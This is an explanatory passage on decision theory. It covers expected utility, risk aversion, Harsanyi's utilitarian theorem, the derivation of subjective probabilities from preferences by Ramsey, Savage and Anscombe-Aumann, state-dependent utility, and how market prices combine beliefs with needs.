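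None of this turns her utilities into beliefs about the world. We worked out the benchmark from her preferences, and she may never have thought about such a draw. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things it could stand for, though they find none of them completely convincing: what she would expect if she stayed out of the choice, a minimum she needs but doesn't know exactly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect to get. If the benchmark were a real belief, news about the job market should change it, and it might well be correlated with the lotteries on offer. But the benchmark rule is only guaranteed to agree with expected utility when the benchmark and the lotteries are independent. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later characterised standard expected utility for acts, too, as the case where the benchmark is independent.

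### Risk aversion and strength of desire

When the outcomes are sums of money, we can draw utility as a curve. The textbook chapter *Risk* considers someone who would rather have £100 for certain than a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble's expected payment is £200. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, so she should take the £100. The first £100 adds 1 to her utility and the next £900 add only 3, so the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises. On a concave curve, the utility of a gamble's expected payment is at least as high as the gamble's expected utility, which is why economists use concave curves to represent risk aversion.

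In the benchmark reading, a concave curve means that low benchmarks are more likely than high ones. Dividing this person's utilities by 4 gives a probability of one quarter that the benchmark is £100 or less, even though those amounts make up just the lowest tenth of the range.

Like Bernoulli, economists usually equate risk aversion with the declining value of additional money. *Risk* objects that the two are unrelated. Someone may value each additional pound less than the last and still love the thrill of gambling, while someone else may value every pound equally but dislike uncertainty.

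The theorem can't separate strength of desire from attitude to risk. Suppose that strength of desire is a real quantity, and write $v(x)$ for how much a person wants $x$ pounds. Ann wants every pound equally, so $v(x)=x$, but she is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected value of $\sqrt{x}$. Beth wants each extra pound less than the last, with $v(x)=\sqrt{x}$, and she has no special feelings about risk, so she ranks gambles by the expected value of $v(x)$. They therefore make the same choice in every gamble over money. For example, both would take £100, with a utility of 10, over a 20% chance of £1,000, with an expected utility of about 6.3. Both satisfy all four conditions, and the theorem assigns them the same utility function, although it measures strength of desire only for Beth.

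Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two kinds of utility in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). Jevons and other early economists used "utility" to mean an amount of satisfaction, which people were supposed to judge by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by people's choices among gambles. The two methods need not give the same numbers, even after rescaling. People can also prefer an outcome for reasons other than their own satisfaction. A father who would rather die than let his child die gives his own death a higher utility than his child's, even though he won't be alive to get any satisfaction from the outcome.

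One way to explain strength of desire without mentioning risk is to compare changes directly. This is one reply to those who think utility measures strength of desire and ask what wanting one thing much more than another could mean, if not a willingness to take larger risks for it. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces the idea to a passage in which the economist Vilfredo Pareto allowed that a consumer can tell which of two changes would satisfy him more. Pareto thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934, and the mathematician Franz Alt soon proved that if the comparisons meet certain conditions, they yield a scale on which the sizes of gaps are meaningful, without using gambles. Roy Allen objected in 1935 that only introspection or questioning, not choice, could support such comparisons.

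So a person may have two utility scales, one from her gambles and one from her comparisons of changes. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two to agree up to a positive affine transformation. Ann's scales don't agree. She places £500 halfway between nothing and £1,000 in strength of desire, but she would swap an even chance of £1,000 for just £250.

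### Adding up utilities across people

The difference between the two scales matters most when someone uses utilities to judge what is good for a society. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, proposed that a person judges a distribution of income impartially if she chooses it as though she had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. If she follows expected utility theory, she will choose the distribution with the highest average utility. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would look only at the worst position they might end up in. *Expected utility* (2002) describes this as an extreme way of weighting outcomes.

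In 1955 Harsanyi added a theorem that doesn't rely on an imaginary choice. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the social ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi saw this as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's welfare. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the social ranking stays the same. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until we have some other way to compare Bob's units with Alice's.

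Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Suppose two people's utilities are in comparable units, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives each 36.

| | Sum of welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | $10+0=10$ |
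| 36 and 36 | 72 | $6+6=12$ |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare picks the unequal policy, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal one. The theorem is still correct, but it would support utilitarianism only if utility were an affine function of welfare, which the conditions on preference don't imply.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in 2017 that the objection assumes welfare already had a definite scale before the theorem. In her view, the word "welfare" was never precise enough to pick out one quantity rather than its square root. If she is right, we can define it more precisely using the utilities, and Harsanyi has defended utilitarianism as far as anyone could coherently ask. This is a good reply if we have no other way to compare the sizes of changes in welfare. But if people can meaningfully say that one change would benefit them twice as much as another, the example above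 describes a real possibility and the objection stands.

### A mental quantity or a convenient description

*The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023) reports no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind. Realists think it does. They can argue that a real quantity, such as strength of desire, would explain why a few numbers fit an agent's preferences over endlessly many gambles. Realists can also say without fallacy that someone prefers A because it has more utility, since on their view the utility exists independently of the preference. Luce and Raiffa's complaint applies only to people who define utility by preference and then use it to explain preference. Ann is a difficulty for realists, however, because her utilities fit her choices perfectly but aren't her strengths of desire. A realist would have to say that they measure a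 mixture of desire and caution.

Constructivists hold that preferences are all there is, and that utilities are a convenient way of writing them down. Baccelli and Mongin make a technical point that supports this view. If we squared every lottery's expected utility, the employee would still rank the reorganisation (now about 0.23) below the sideways move (now 0.25). If we instead squared the outcomes' utilities before averaging, that ranking would reverse. So the gaps between utilities are fixed only once we choose to represent her preferences by averages. Baccelli and Mongin call such a utility function relatively cardinal. A realist who thinks that the gaps are in the agent's mind has to argue that averaging is more than one convenient format among several.

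However, constructivists don't have to think that preferences are only rankings. Baccelli and Mongin point out that even if utility only represents preferences, it could still represent how much stronger someone's preference for hot chocolate over coffee is than their preference for tea over herbal tea. They attribute this position to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wanted to base such comparisons on choices as well as introspection, and they cautiously defend the possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome instead takes a higher utility to mean that an outcome is objectively better, whatever the agent prefers.

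## How can probabilities be derived from preferences as well?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from gambles with stated probabilities, but nobody can tell the employee that she has exactly a 60% chance of keeping her present job. She has to judge for herself whether her team will survive the reorganisation. She keeps her job if she has waited and the team survives, but the company dismisses her if it cuts the team.

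Suppose she decides to wait instead of taking the sideways move. With utilities of 0.8 for her present job, 0.5 for the sideways move and 0 for dismissal, waiting is better only if she thinks her team has more than a 62.5% chance of surviving. But if dismissal had a utility of 0.3, waiting would be better at any chance above 40%. So her choice alone doesn't show whether she is confident about her team or just not very afraid of dismissal. We could work out her probability from her utilities, or build her utilities from her probabilities as before, but we start with neither.

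Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, objected to simply asking a person how likely she thinks something is. He said that many people doubt whether "more probable to me than" has a clear meaning without further analysis. He also thought that a state of mind that affected only people's answers to questions would have no bearing on a theory of decision. He was, however, content to ask people what they would do in a given situation.

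### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published after his death, Ramsey (1931) begins with one belief whose strength we can find without knowing any utilities. The belief must concern a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral, but "my football team will win" is not neutral for a fan, because the result adds pleasure or disappointment to any prize.

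Now take two prizes, $X$ and $Y$, that she does not find equally good. Offer her $X$ on heads and $Y$ on tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she is indifferent to swapping them, and $b$ is her probability of heads, then

$$b\,u(X)+(1-b)\,u(Y)=b\,u(Y)+(1-b)\,u(X).$$

This rearranges to $(2b-1)(u(X)-u(Y))=0$. The prizes have different utilities, so $b$ must be one half, however far apart the utilities are.

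The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* make clear that this calculation relies on Ramsey's assumption that people rank gambles by expected utility. It also assumes that her probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1. Someone who gave each a probability of 0.4 would be just as indifferent to the swap, and we would wrongly record 0.5. So the method measures an agent's beliefs only if she already fits the theory, and it can't by itself show that she does. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript from 1929, Ramsey stopped treating the account as psychology and presented the laws of probability as a consistency condition on acting to maximise expected utility.

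We can now use the coin to compare the gaps between her utilities. If she finds "$A$ on heads, $D$ on tails" exactly as good as "$B$ on heads, $C$ on tails", then $u(A)+u(D)=u(B)+u(C)$, so the gap between $A$ and $B$ equals the gap between $C$ and $D$. Suppose promotion has utility 1 and dismissal has utility 0. The employee finds the sideways move as good as promotion on heads and dismissal on tails, so its utility is 0.5. An outcome halfway between the sideways move and promotion has utility 0.75, and further halving gives 0.875, 0.8125 and so on. If there are enough outcomes to keep halving the gaps, we can place her present job between closer and closer values, which narrow in on 0.8. This method uses only the probability one half, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale used every probability from 0 to 1.

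With the utilities in place, we can measure her probability for any other proposition. Suppose that getting $C$ for certain is exactly as good to her as getting $A$ if the proposition is true and $B$ if it is false. Then $u(C)=P\,u(A)+(1-P)\,u(B)$, and so

$$P=\frac{u(C)-u(B)}{u(A)-u(B)}.$$

Let the proposition be that her team survives, and let $A$ be her present job, $B$ dismissal and $C$ the sideways move. If she is indifferent between waiting and the sideways move, her probability that the team survives is

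$$\frac{0.5-0}{0.8-0}=0.625.$$

The probability is a ratio of two utility gaps, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

Philosophers have often questioned whether ethically neutral propositions make sense or exist. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott also calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that keeps much of Ramsey's approach but doesn't use ethically neutral propositions.

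### Savage's method

Savage derived a person's probabilities from their preferences first, and then their utilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) credits him with combining subjective probability and subjective utility in a single theory of rational preference, and so with justifying the personal prior probabilities that Bayesian statisticians use.

Savage starts with which of two events a person would rather bet on. In his example, a man is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer him a dollar if he picks a good egg, and promise to exchange both eggs for good ones either way. If he picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks it more likely to be good. Because of the promised exchange, the man doesn't have to consider his breakfast, and the state of the eggs is irrelevant to him apart from the bet, much as Ramsey wanted his proposition to be.

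Bets like this rank events by likelihood, and the ranking behaves as we would expect of probabilities. For example, if a person would rather bet on one event than another, she would still prefer that bet if both bets also paid out on a third event that can't happen together with either of the first two. But the ranking doesn't yet give each event a numerical probability.

One way to put a number on the employee's probability for an event is to compare bets on it with bets on coin tosses. Suppose she is indifferent about which of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses she bets on. If she would rather bet on her team's survival than on a set of 639 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 641 sequences than on survival, then her probability of survival is between 639/1024 and 641/1024, or roughly 0.624 to 0.626. Using more tosses can narrow this range as far as we like. Savage credits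 de Finetti with showing that numerical probabilities follow if the possible states can be divided into arbitrarily many equally likely events, but Savage admits that a coin she firmly believes to be fair is "a considerable idealization".

Savage derived utilities last. Once every event has a probability, each act gives its outcomes with definite probabilities, as a lottery does, so he could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, consider this a detour and derive expected utility directly from preferences among acts.

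### Savage's conditions

Savage numbered his conditions P1 to P7. P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many.

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Ordering (P1) | Her preferences among acts are complete and transitive. |
| Sure-thing principle (P2) | If two acts give the same outcome whenever some event happens, it doesn't matter to her preference between them what that outcome is. |
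| Stable tastes (P3) | If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it given any event that she doesn't regard as virtually impossible. |
| Irrelevance of the prize (P4) | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. |
| Something at stake (P5) | She prefers at least one outcome to another. |
| Small events (P6) | If she prefers one act to another, the states divide into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them, however drastically, won't reverse her preference. |

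Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting to find out. Savage thought that no other principle of decision beyond logic is so readily accepted, except perhaps the ordering condition.

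This version of the principle refers to what the businessman would do if he *knew* something, but Savage's theory does not represent knowledge. The formal condition achieves the same effect by comparing acts whose outcomes differ only if the event happens. Suppose the company may call off the reorganisation, in which case the employee would stay in her present job even if she had applied to move.

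| | Team survives | Company cuts team | Company calls off reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | present job | dismissal | present job |
| Apply to move | sideways move | sideways move | present job |

If we change the last column so that she gets promotion there whichever option she picks, the principle requires her preference between waiting and applying to stay the same. We can then use that preference to define which option she prefers given that the reorganisation goes ahead. It also determines what she should plan to do if she will find out whether it goes ahead before applying. Savage shows that a best plan can have her apply after a go-ahead only if she finds applying at least as good as waiting, given that the reorganisation goes ahead.

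This condition plays much the same role as independence did for lotteries, so both face the challenge that the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. He described choices in which many people do let a shared outcome affect their preference.

The conditions on tastes and prizes are needed because, without them, a person's choice between bets can reflect how useful the prize would be instead of how likely each event is. Suppose the employee's probability that her team survives is 0.625, and that £100 has a utility of 1 to her if she has a job and 2 if she is unemployed. A bet that pays £100 if her team survives then has an expected utility of $0.625\times 1=0.625$, and one that pays £100 if the team is cut has an expected utility of $0.375\times 2=0.75$. She would rather bet on the cut, even though she thinks it is less likely.

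Suppose also that £10 million would matter equally to her with or without a job. She would then bet on her team's survival for that prize, though she bets on the cut for the small one, so her bets suggest opposite beliefs about which is more likely. She prefers more money to less in either case, so her tastes are stable in Savage's sense, but she violates the condition that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event she bets on. If instead every sum were worth twice as much to her without a job, she would satisfy both conditions and still bet on the event she thinks less likely. This is one reason to doubt that the derived probabilities must be her beliefs.

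Savage's remedy is to describe outcomes more fully, as with the bathing suit that is worth more at the beach. The employee's outcomes would be "£100 and a job" and "£100 and no job", which can have different utilities. Savage also allowed that the size of a prize might affect a bet because a penny might not be worth the trouble of thinking carefully. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

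The small-events condition replaces the fair coin. It is logically stronger than assuming that the states divide into equally likely events, but Savage found it easier to accept. The employee would violate the condition if she dreaded dismissal so much that no promotion could compensate for any chance of it. However finely we divide the states, at least one of the events has some chance of happening, and making dismissal the outcome in that event would reverse her preference for promotion over the sideways move.

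The condition also requires infinitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace it with two weaker assumptions. One rules out an infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that are not virtually impossible. The other is that if improving an outcome throughout some event would turn a worse act into the better of two, then improving it in some part of that event would make the two acts equally good. A roll of a fair die, with one good prize and one bad one, satisfies their assumptions but not Savage's.

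To explain why anyone should meet such conditions, Savage compared them to logic, as a way to check his own decisions for consistency. He admitted that he couldn't really refute someone who preferred to follow their own taste. He could only report that he felt uncomfortable when he noticed that his preferences were circular, much as he did when he found that his beliefs contradicted each other.

### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

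In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much shorter derivation by adding lotteries with known chances. They distinguished roulette lotteries, where the chances are known, from horse lotteries, where the prize depends on something like a race and people have to judge the chances themselves. An act gives a roulette lottery in each state. For example, one act is "if my team survives, a 50% chance of promotion and otherwise dismissal; if the company cuts it, the sideways move."

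This lets us compare a bet directly with a known chance. *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a reader's notes on their paper, singles out this idea as clever. We offer the employee promotion if her team survives and dismissal if it doesn't. We then offer her promotion with a known chance $q$ and dismissal otherwise, and adjust $q$ until she finds the two offers equally good. If this happens at $q = 0.625$, her probability that the team survives is 0.625. It doesn't matter how much she wants promotion, as long as she wants it equally whether or not the team survives.

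The full theorem uses the same mathematics as the earlier one. Acts can be mixed state by state, so HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* simply applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions to acts instead of lotteries. With finitely many states, these conditions imply that she ranks acts by a sum with a separate utility function for each state:

$$V(f)=u_1(f(s_1))+u_2(f(s_2))+\dots+u_n(f(s_n)).$$

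There are no probabilities in this formula yet. To get them, we also have to assume that she ranks roulette lotteries in the same way in every state that matters to her. Each $u_i$ is then a multiple of one utility function $u$, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Say that the employee's sum is

$$V(f)=5\,u(f(\text{survives}))+3\,u(f(\text{cut})).$$

She would therefore give up 6 percentage points of her chance of promotion if her team survives, in exchange for 10 more points if the company cuts it, because $5\times 6=3\times 10$. Dividing the formula by 8 leaves her ranking unchanged and turns the multipliers into 0.625 and 0.375. These add up to 1, and they are her probabilities that the team survives and that it is cut. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) also first introduces probabilities as numbers by which an agent must be multiplying utilities,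 and only then calls them "probabilities".

The shortcut works with as few as two states, but unlike Savage's approach, it assumes that the agent already understands and accepts some probabilities. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) later combined the advantages of both approaches by using preferences alone to define mixtures of acts that obey the same algebra as mixtures with known chances.

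Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes a more modest view of expected utility analysis when no chances are known. He regards it as an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. If the employee knows almost nothing about the company's plans, she may find it hard to say whether her team's prospects are like a 62.5% chance at roulette or a 50% one.

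### What each theorem assumes and fixes

| | What the agent ranks | Source of the probabilities | What has to be available | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | lotteries | stated in advance | every mixture of two lotteries | utilities, up to a positive affine transformation |
| Ramsey | outcomes and gambles on propositions | ratios of utility gaps, starting from one proposition with probability one half | an ethically neutral proposition, and outcomes that fill the gaps between others | probabilities; utilities up to a positive affine transformation |
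| Savage | acts | bets on events | infinitely many states, and every outcome in every state | probabilities; utilities up to a positive affine transformation |
| Anscombe and Aumann | acts that give a lottery in each state | bets compared with known chances | lotteries with known chances, and every such lottery in every state | probabilities; utilities up to a positive affine transformation |

The probabilities are unique only if we use the same utility function in every state. Savage's theorem also guarantees that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up correctly only when there are finitely many events. Abdellaoui and Wakker leave the infinite case open, but show which further condition on preferences would settle it.

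### Can every outcome occur in every state?

Savage assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which gives that outcome whatever happens. Many of these acts seem impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that no act could bring about total bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor wipes out the human race. For any two outcomes and any event, Savage also needs an act that gives one outcome if the event happens and the other if it doesn't, such as total bliss if a plague kills everyone and total misery if it doesn't.

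Savage's remedy for changing tastes makes the objection especially awkward. It requires us to describe each outcome in enough detail that its utility is the same in every state, but the more detail we include, the fewer states the outcome can occur in. For example, the employee could receive "£100" whether or not the company cuts their team, but "£100 and the job I kept because my team survived" is possible only if the team survives.

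Risk itself is another example. Suppose the employee cares about the anxiety of having run a risk, and we include it in the outcome, as in "promotion after a nerve-racking gamble". A constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so it involves no risk and can't have that outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* concludes that Savage's framework doesn't allow risk to count as a consequence of an act.

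Savage's defenders can reply that the agent only has to rank these acts in her imagination, since people do have preferences about things they could never bring about. But Savage thought it very important that decisions between acts should determine preference, at least in principle, and no one can face a decision between impossible acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly objects that the agent has to rank acts she considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

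Luce and David Krantz weakened the assumptions about acts in 1971, though the philosopher James Joyce argued in 1999 that their theory still required an implausibly rich set of acts. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other and that we assign utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This is far more plausible, since the employee can probably think of two outcomes that could each occur in every state she is considering, such as winning a small sum and winning nothing.

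The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without constant acts. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome learning that they are true, and the same propositions have both probabilities and utilities. She never has to consider bliss after a meteor strike unless she thinks that it could happen. But her preferences no longer determine a unique probability function, and two functions that fit them equally well can differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Joyce restored uniqueness by adding a separate ranking of propositions by likelihood, with its own conditions, so his theorem doesn't derive comparisons of likelihood from preferences alone.

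## Can the same choices be explained by different probabilities and different utilities?

The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, we can change an agent's probabilities, adjust her utilities to compensate, and predict the same choices.

Suppose a farmer has to choose between barley and sunflowers without knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. Here are two descriptions of her.

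| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wet summer, a dry summer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Utility of barley if wet, if dry | 8, 4 | 5, 10 |
| Utility of sunflowers if wet, if dry | 2, 8 | 1.25, 20 |
| Expected utility of barley | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of sunflowers | 5 | 5 |

The second description multiplies every utility in a wet summer by 0.625 and every utility in a dry summer by 2.5. Since $0.8\times 0.625$ and $0.2\times 2.5$ are both 0.5, these crops and any other act have the same expected utility under both descriptions. Judging by her choices, the farmer might think the two summers are equally likely, or she might expect rain but care four times as much about her harvest when the summer is dry.

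We can do the same with any number of states. Let $P$ be the agent's original probabilities, and let $Q$ be any others that give every state a probability above zero. Then for each state $s$ and outcome $x$,

$$P(s)\,u(x)=Q(s)\times\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x).$$

If we treat the fraction times $u(x)$ as the utility of $x$ in state $s$, every act keeps the same expected utility, so her choices determine only the product of probability and utility. As Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, we could even describe any such agent as thinking all the states are equally likely.

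Savage's conditions can't rule out the second description, because they are conditions on preferences, and the farmer's preferences are the same in both descriptions. The economist Edi Karni therefore calls state-independent utility a convention we adopt to get unique probabilities. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) adds that we could let the probabilities and utilities vary with the act. For example, we could assign a higher probability to a wet summer if the farmer plants sunflowers, and change the utilities of her sunflower harvests to compensate.

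### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife wants his honest opinion of her chances before she agrees to it. To find out his opinion, she asks a decision theorist to offer him bets.

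Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but he would enjoy money half as much if she died. A pound paid if it succeeds adds $0.5\times 1=0.5$ to his expected utility, and a pound paid if it fails adds $0.5\times 0.5=0.25$. He is therefore indifferent between £1 on success and £2 on failure. Savage's method would give success a probability of two thirds, although Mr Smith thinks it is one half.

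If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would have no interest in a bet on failure at any odds. The method would then give failure a probability of zero. In both cases his preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, so the decision theorist could not tell from his bets that the inferred probabilities were wrong.

Other reactions would be easier to notice. If Mr Smith would give up all worldly goods after his wife's death and prefer less money, he would rather bet on something impossible than on the operation failing. This violates Savage's condition that tastes must be stable. If he would become more cautious with money, the event he chooses to bet on could depend on the size of the prize, and this violates another condition. But even when an agent meets every condition, Baccelli thinks only one conclusion about the agent's beliefs is safe. If the agent's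 preferences can depend on what he gets in some event, he must give that event a probability above zero.

Savage replied to Aumann with his usual remedy, which is to describe the outcomes more fully, for example as "£50 and the operation has failed". This again requires the agent to rank impossible acts. Baccelli also objects that the remedy rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even though insurance economists routinely use it when they assume that the utility of money depends on a person's health.

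Ramsey's coin has the same problem. Someone who is indifferent to swapping the prizes might give heads a probability of one third instead of one half, and value every prize twice as much if the coin lands heads. Ramsey required that she not care about the coin itself, but we can't tell from her indifference to swapping the prizes whether she meets this requirement.

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1990 that it isn't enough to assume state-independent utility. In their example, a crown buys one florin in state A and two in state B, and an investor is indifferent between receiving a crown in A and receiving a crown in B. If a crown has the same utility in both states, she must think A and B are equally likely.

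But a crown in B is worth two florins there, so she is also indifferent between one florin in A and two florins in B. We could just as well assume that a florin has the same utility in both states. For small sums, where each extra florin adds about the same utility, we would then conclude that she considers A twice as likely as B. Both calculations assume state-independent utility, but they lead to different conclusions about her beliefs.

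### Ways to recover the beliefs

Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking a person about imaginary lotteries as well as ordinary bets. Each lottery states the chances of combined outcomes such as "£50 and the operation has succeeded". Mr Smith has to answer as if those chances were correct, whatever he believes about the operation.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely in the lottery, and he finds an extra £1 after success as good as an extra £2 after failure. Then money matters half as much to him after failure. This fully explains the 2 to 1 ratio in his ordinary bets, so his own probabilities of success and failure must be equal. If he had found an extra pound equally good in either case, the ratio would have to come from his beliefs, and his probability of success would be two thirds.

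The method works only if a man's preferences about money after success, and after failure, are the same in the imaginary lotteries as in the real bets. It can't give a probability if he would be completely indifferent to money after his wife's death. It can at least show whether he ignores bets on failure because he thinks failure is impossible or because he wouldn't care about the winnings.

The drawback is that the method needs some preferences we can't observe. A person chooses using the beliefs he has, so he never faces a choice between a lottery with a 30% chance of success and one with a 70% chance if he believes neither figure. Baccelli argues in his earlier paper that any complete solution has to use preferences like these, which can't be observed in choices.

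Starting in 1961, Drèze developed a different approach, using cases where the agent can influence the event. If Mr Smith could pay to improve the chance of success, the amount he would pay would be evidence of how much better his life would be with his wife alive. Ordinary bets don't provide this evidence, because they change only how much money he has in each case.

However, ordinary bets are harder to interpret when the bettor can influence the outcome. Drèze imagined an archer who gets $100 if he misses a target. He may miss on purpose, so his eagerness to take the bet tells us little about how good he thinks his aim is. In *States and Eventualities*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues argue that decision theory implicitly assumes that a state is independent of the process by which we observe preferences. They think this limits how far choices can measure beliefs.

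Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only when the agent has some influence over the states. Baccelli disagreed in 2019, arguing that the assumptions under which such influence is enough to separate them also make it unnecessary. He also argued that the problem is less severe for agents who follow certain rules other than expected utility.

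We can also leave probability and utility unseparated, because many economic predictions require only their product for each outcome in each state. An insurer can use these products to predict which policies someone will buy. But it would need the probabilities themselves if it wanted expert opinion about a rare disaster for which it had few records.

### Market prices

Prices also combine how likely people think a state is with how much they need money in it. Suppose everyone agrees that a boom and a slump are equally likely next year, and that an extra dollar matters three times as much in a slump. Interest rates are zero, so a certain dollar next year costs a dollar today. One claim pays a dollar in a slump and another pays a dollar in a boom. Their prices are in the ratio

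$$0.5\times 3 : 0.5\times 1 = 3:1.$$

Someone who buys both claims is certain to get a dollar, so the two prices must add up to 1. The slump claim therefore costs 0.75 and the boom claim costs 0.25.

Economists call 0.75 and 0.25 risk-neutral probabilities. They are the beliefs that would make these prices fair to someone who cared only about expected payments. They also give the price of anything else that pays different amounts in the two states. For example, a share that will be worth $40 in a slump and $120 in a boom has an expected payment of $80, but its price is

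$$0.75\times 40+0.25\times 120=60.$$

Buyers pay $20 less than the share's expected payment because it pays most when they need money least. Insurance that pays $100 in a slump costs $75, although its expected payment is $50. These prices can make sense even if everyone is right about the chance of a slump.

A trader can use risk-neutral probabilities to price a complicated contract without knowing what anyone believes, but it would be a mistake to use them as a forecast. People who think a slump has a probability of 0.75, and who value a dollar equally whether or not one occurs, would set the same prices as people who think the probability is 0.6 and value a dollar twice as much in a slump as otherwise.

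On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens. The same ambiguity applies to their prices in principle, but it hardly matters for a contract on a film award, since few traders' need for money depends on who wins. A contract on a recession is more like the slump claim, so its price could be well above the probability traders assign to one.

Disagreement between traders creates another difficulty, which the economist Charles Manski analysed in 2006. Suppose the traders have equal budgets, care only about expected payments, and each stake everything on the side they think is underpriced. At a price of $\pi$, a dollar buys $1/\pi$ contracts on the event or $1/(1-\pi)$ contracts against it. Every contract has two sides, so if a fraction $f$ of the traders bet on the event,

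$$\frac{f}{\pi}=\frac{1-f}{1-\pi},\quad\text{and so}\quad f=\pi.$$

A price of 0.60 then means that 60% of traders think the event has a probability above 0.60. The average probability across all traders could be anywhere from about 0.36 to about 0.84. It is near 0.36 if the 60% think the probability is barely above 0.60 and the rest think the event is impossible. It is near 0.84 if the 60% are certain the event will happen and the rest think its probability is just below 0.60.

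The result depends on traders staking everything they have. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed, also in 2006, that if traders have logarithmic utility, like Bernoulli's, the price equals their average probability, weighted by their wealth. Such traders stake more the further their own probability is from the price. A price is therefore a reasonable estimate of the traders' average probability if they bet roughly this way, trading costs are low, and the event barely affects how much they need the money.

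We can separately test whether that average is accurate by comparing prices with what happened. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen did this in 2013 and found that prices were fairly accurate for events in the near future but biased for events further away.

### When propositions carry both numbers

In Bolker and Jeffrey's theory, where the agent ranks propositions as possible news, each proposition $A$ has a probability $P(A)$ and a utility $V(A)$. As *Risk* explains, the proposition "$A$ or $B$" takes the place of a gamble. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, its utility is the average

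$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Let $Q(A)$ be the product $P(A)V(A)$. We get $P$ and $Q$ for "$A$ or $B$" by adding their values for $A$ and for $B$, and the utility of any proposition is the ratio $Q/P$. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's conditions as guaranteeing a representation by a ratio of two measures, which are quantities that add in this way. The agent's preferences show only which propositions have higher ratios, and other choices of $P$ and $Q$ can give the same order.

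To find them, we choose four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and set

$$P'=P\,(cV+d),\qquad V'=\frac{aV+b}{cV+d}.$$

The new probabilities have to be positive, so $cV+d$ must be above zero for every proposition with a positive probability. A proposition that is certain must keep a probability of 1, so $cV+d$ must equal 1 when $V$ is the utility of that proposition. Finally, $ad-bc$ must be positive. This keeps the ranking the same, because for any two propositions

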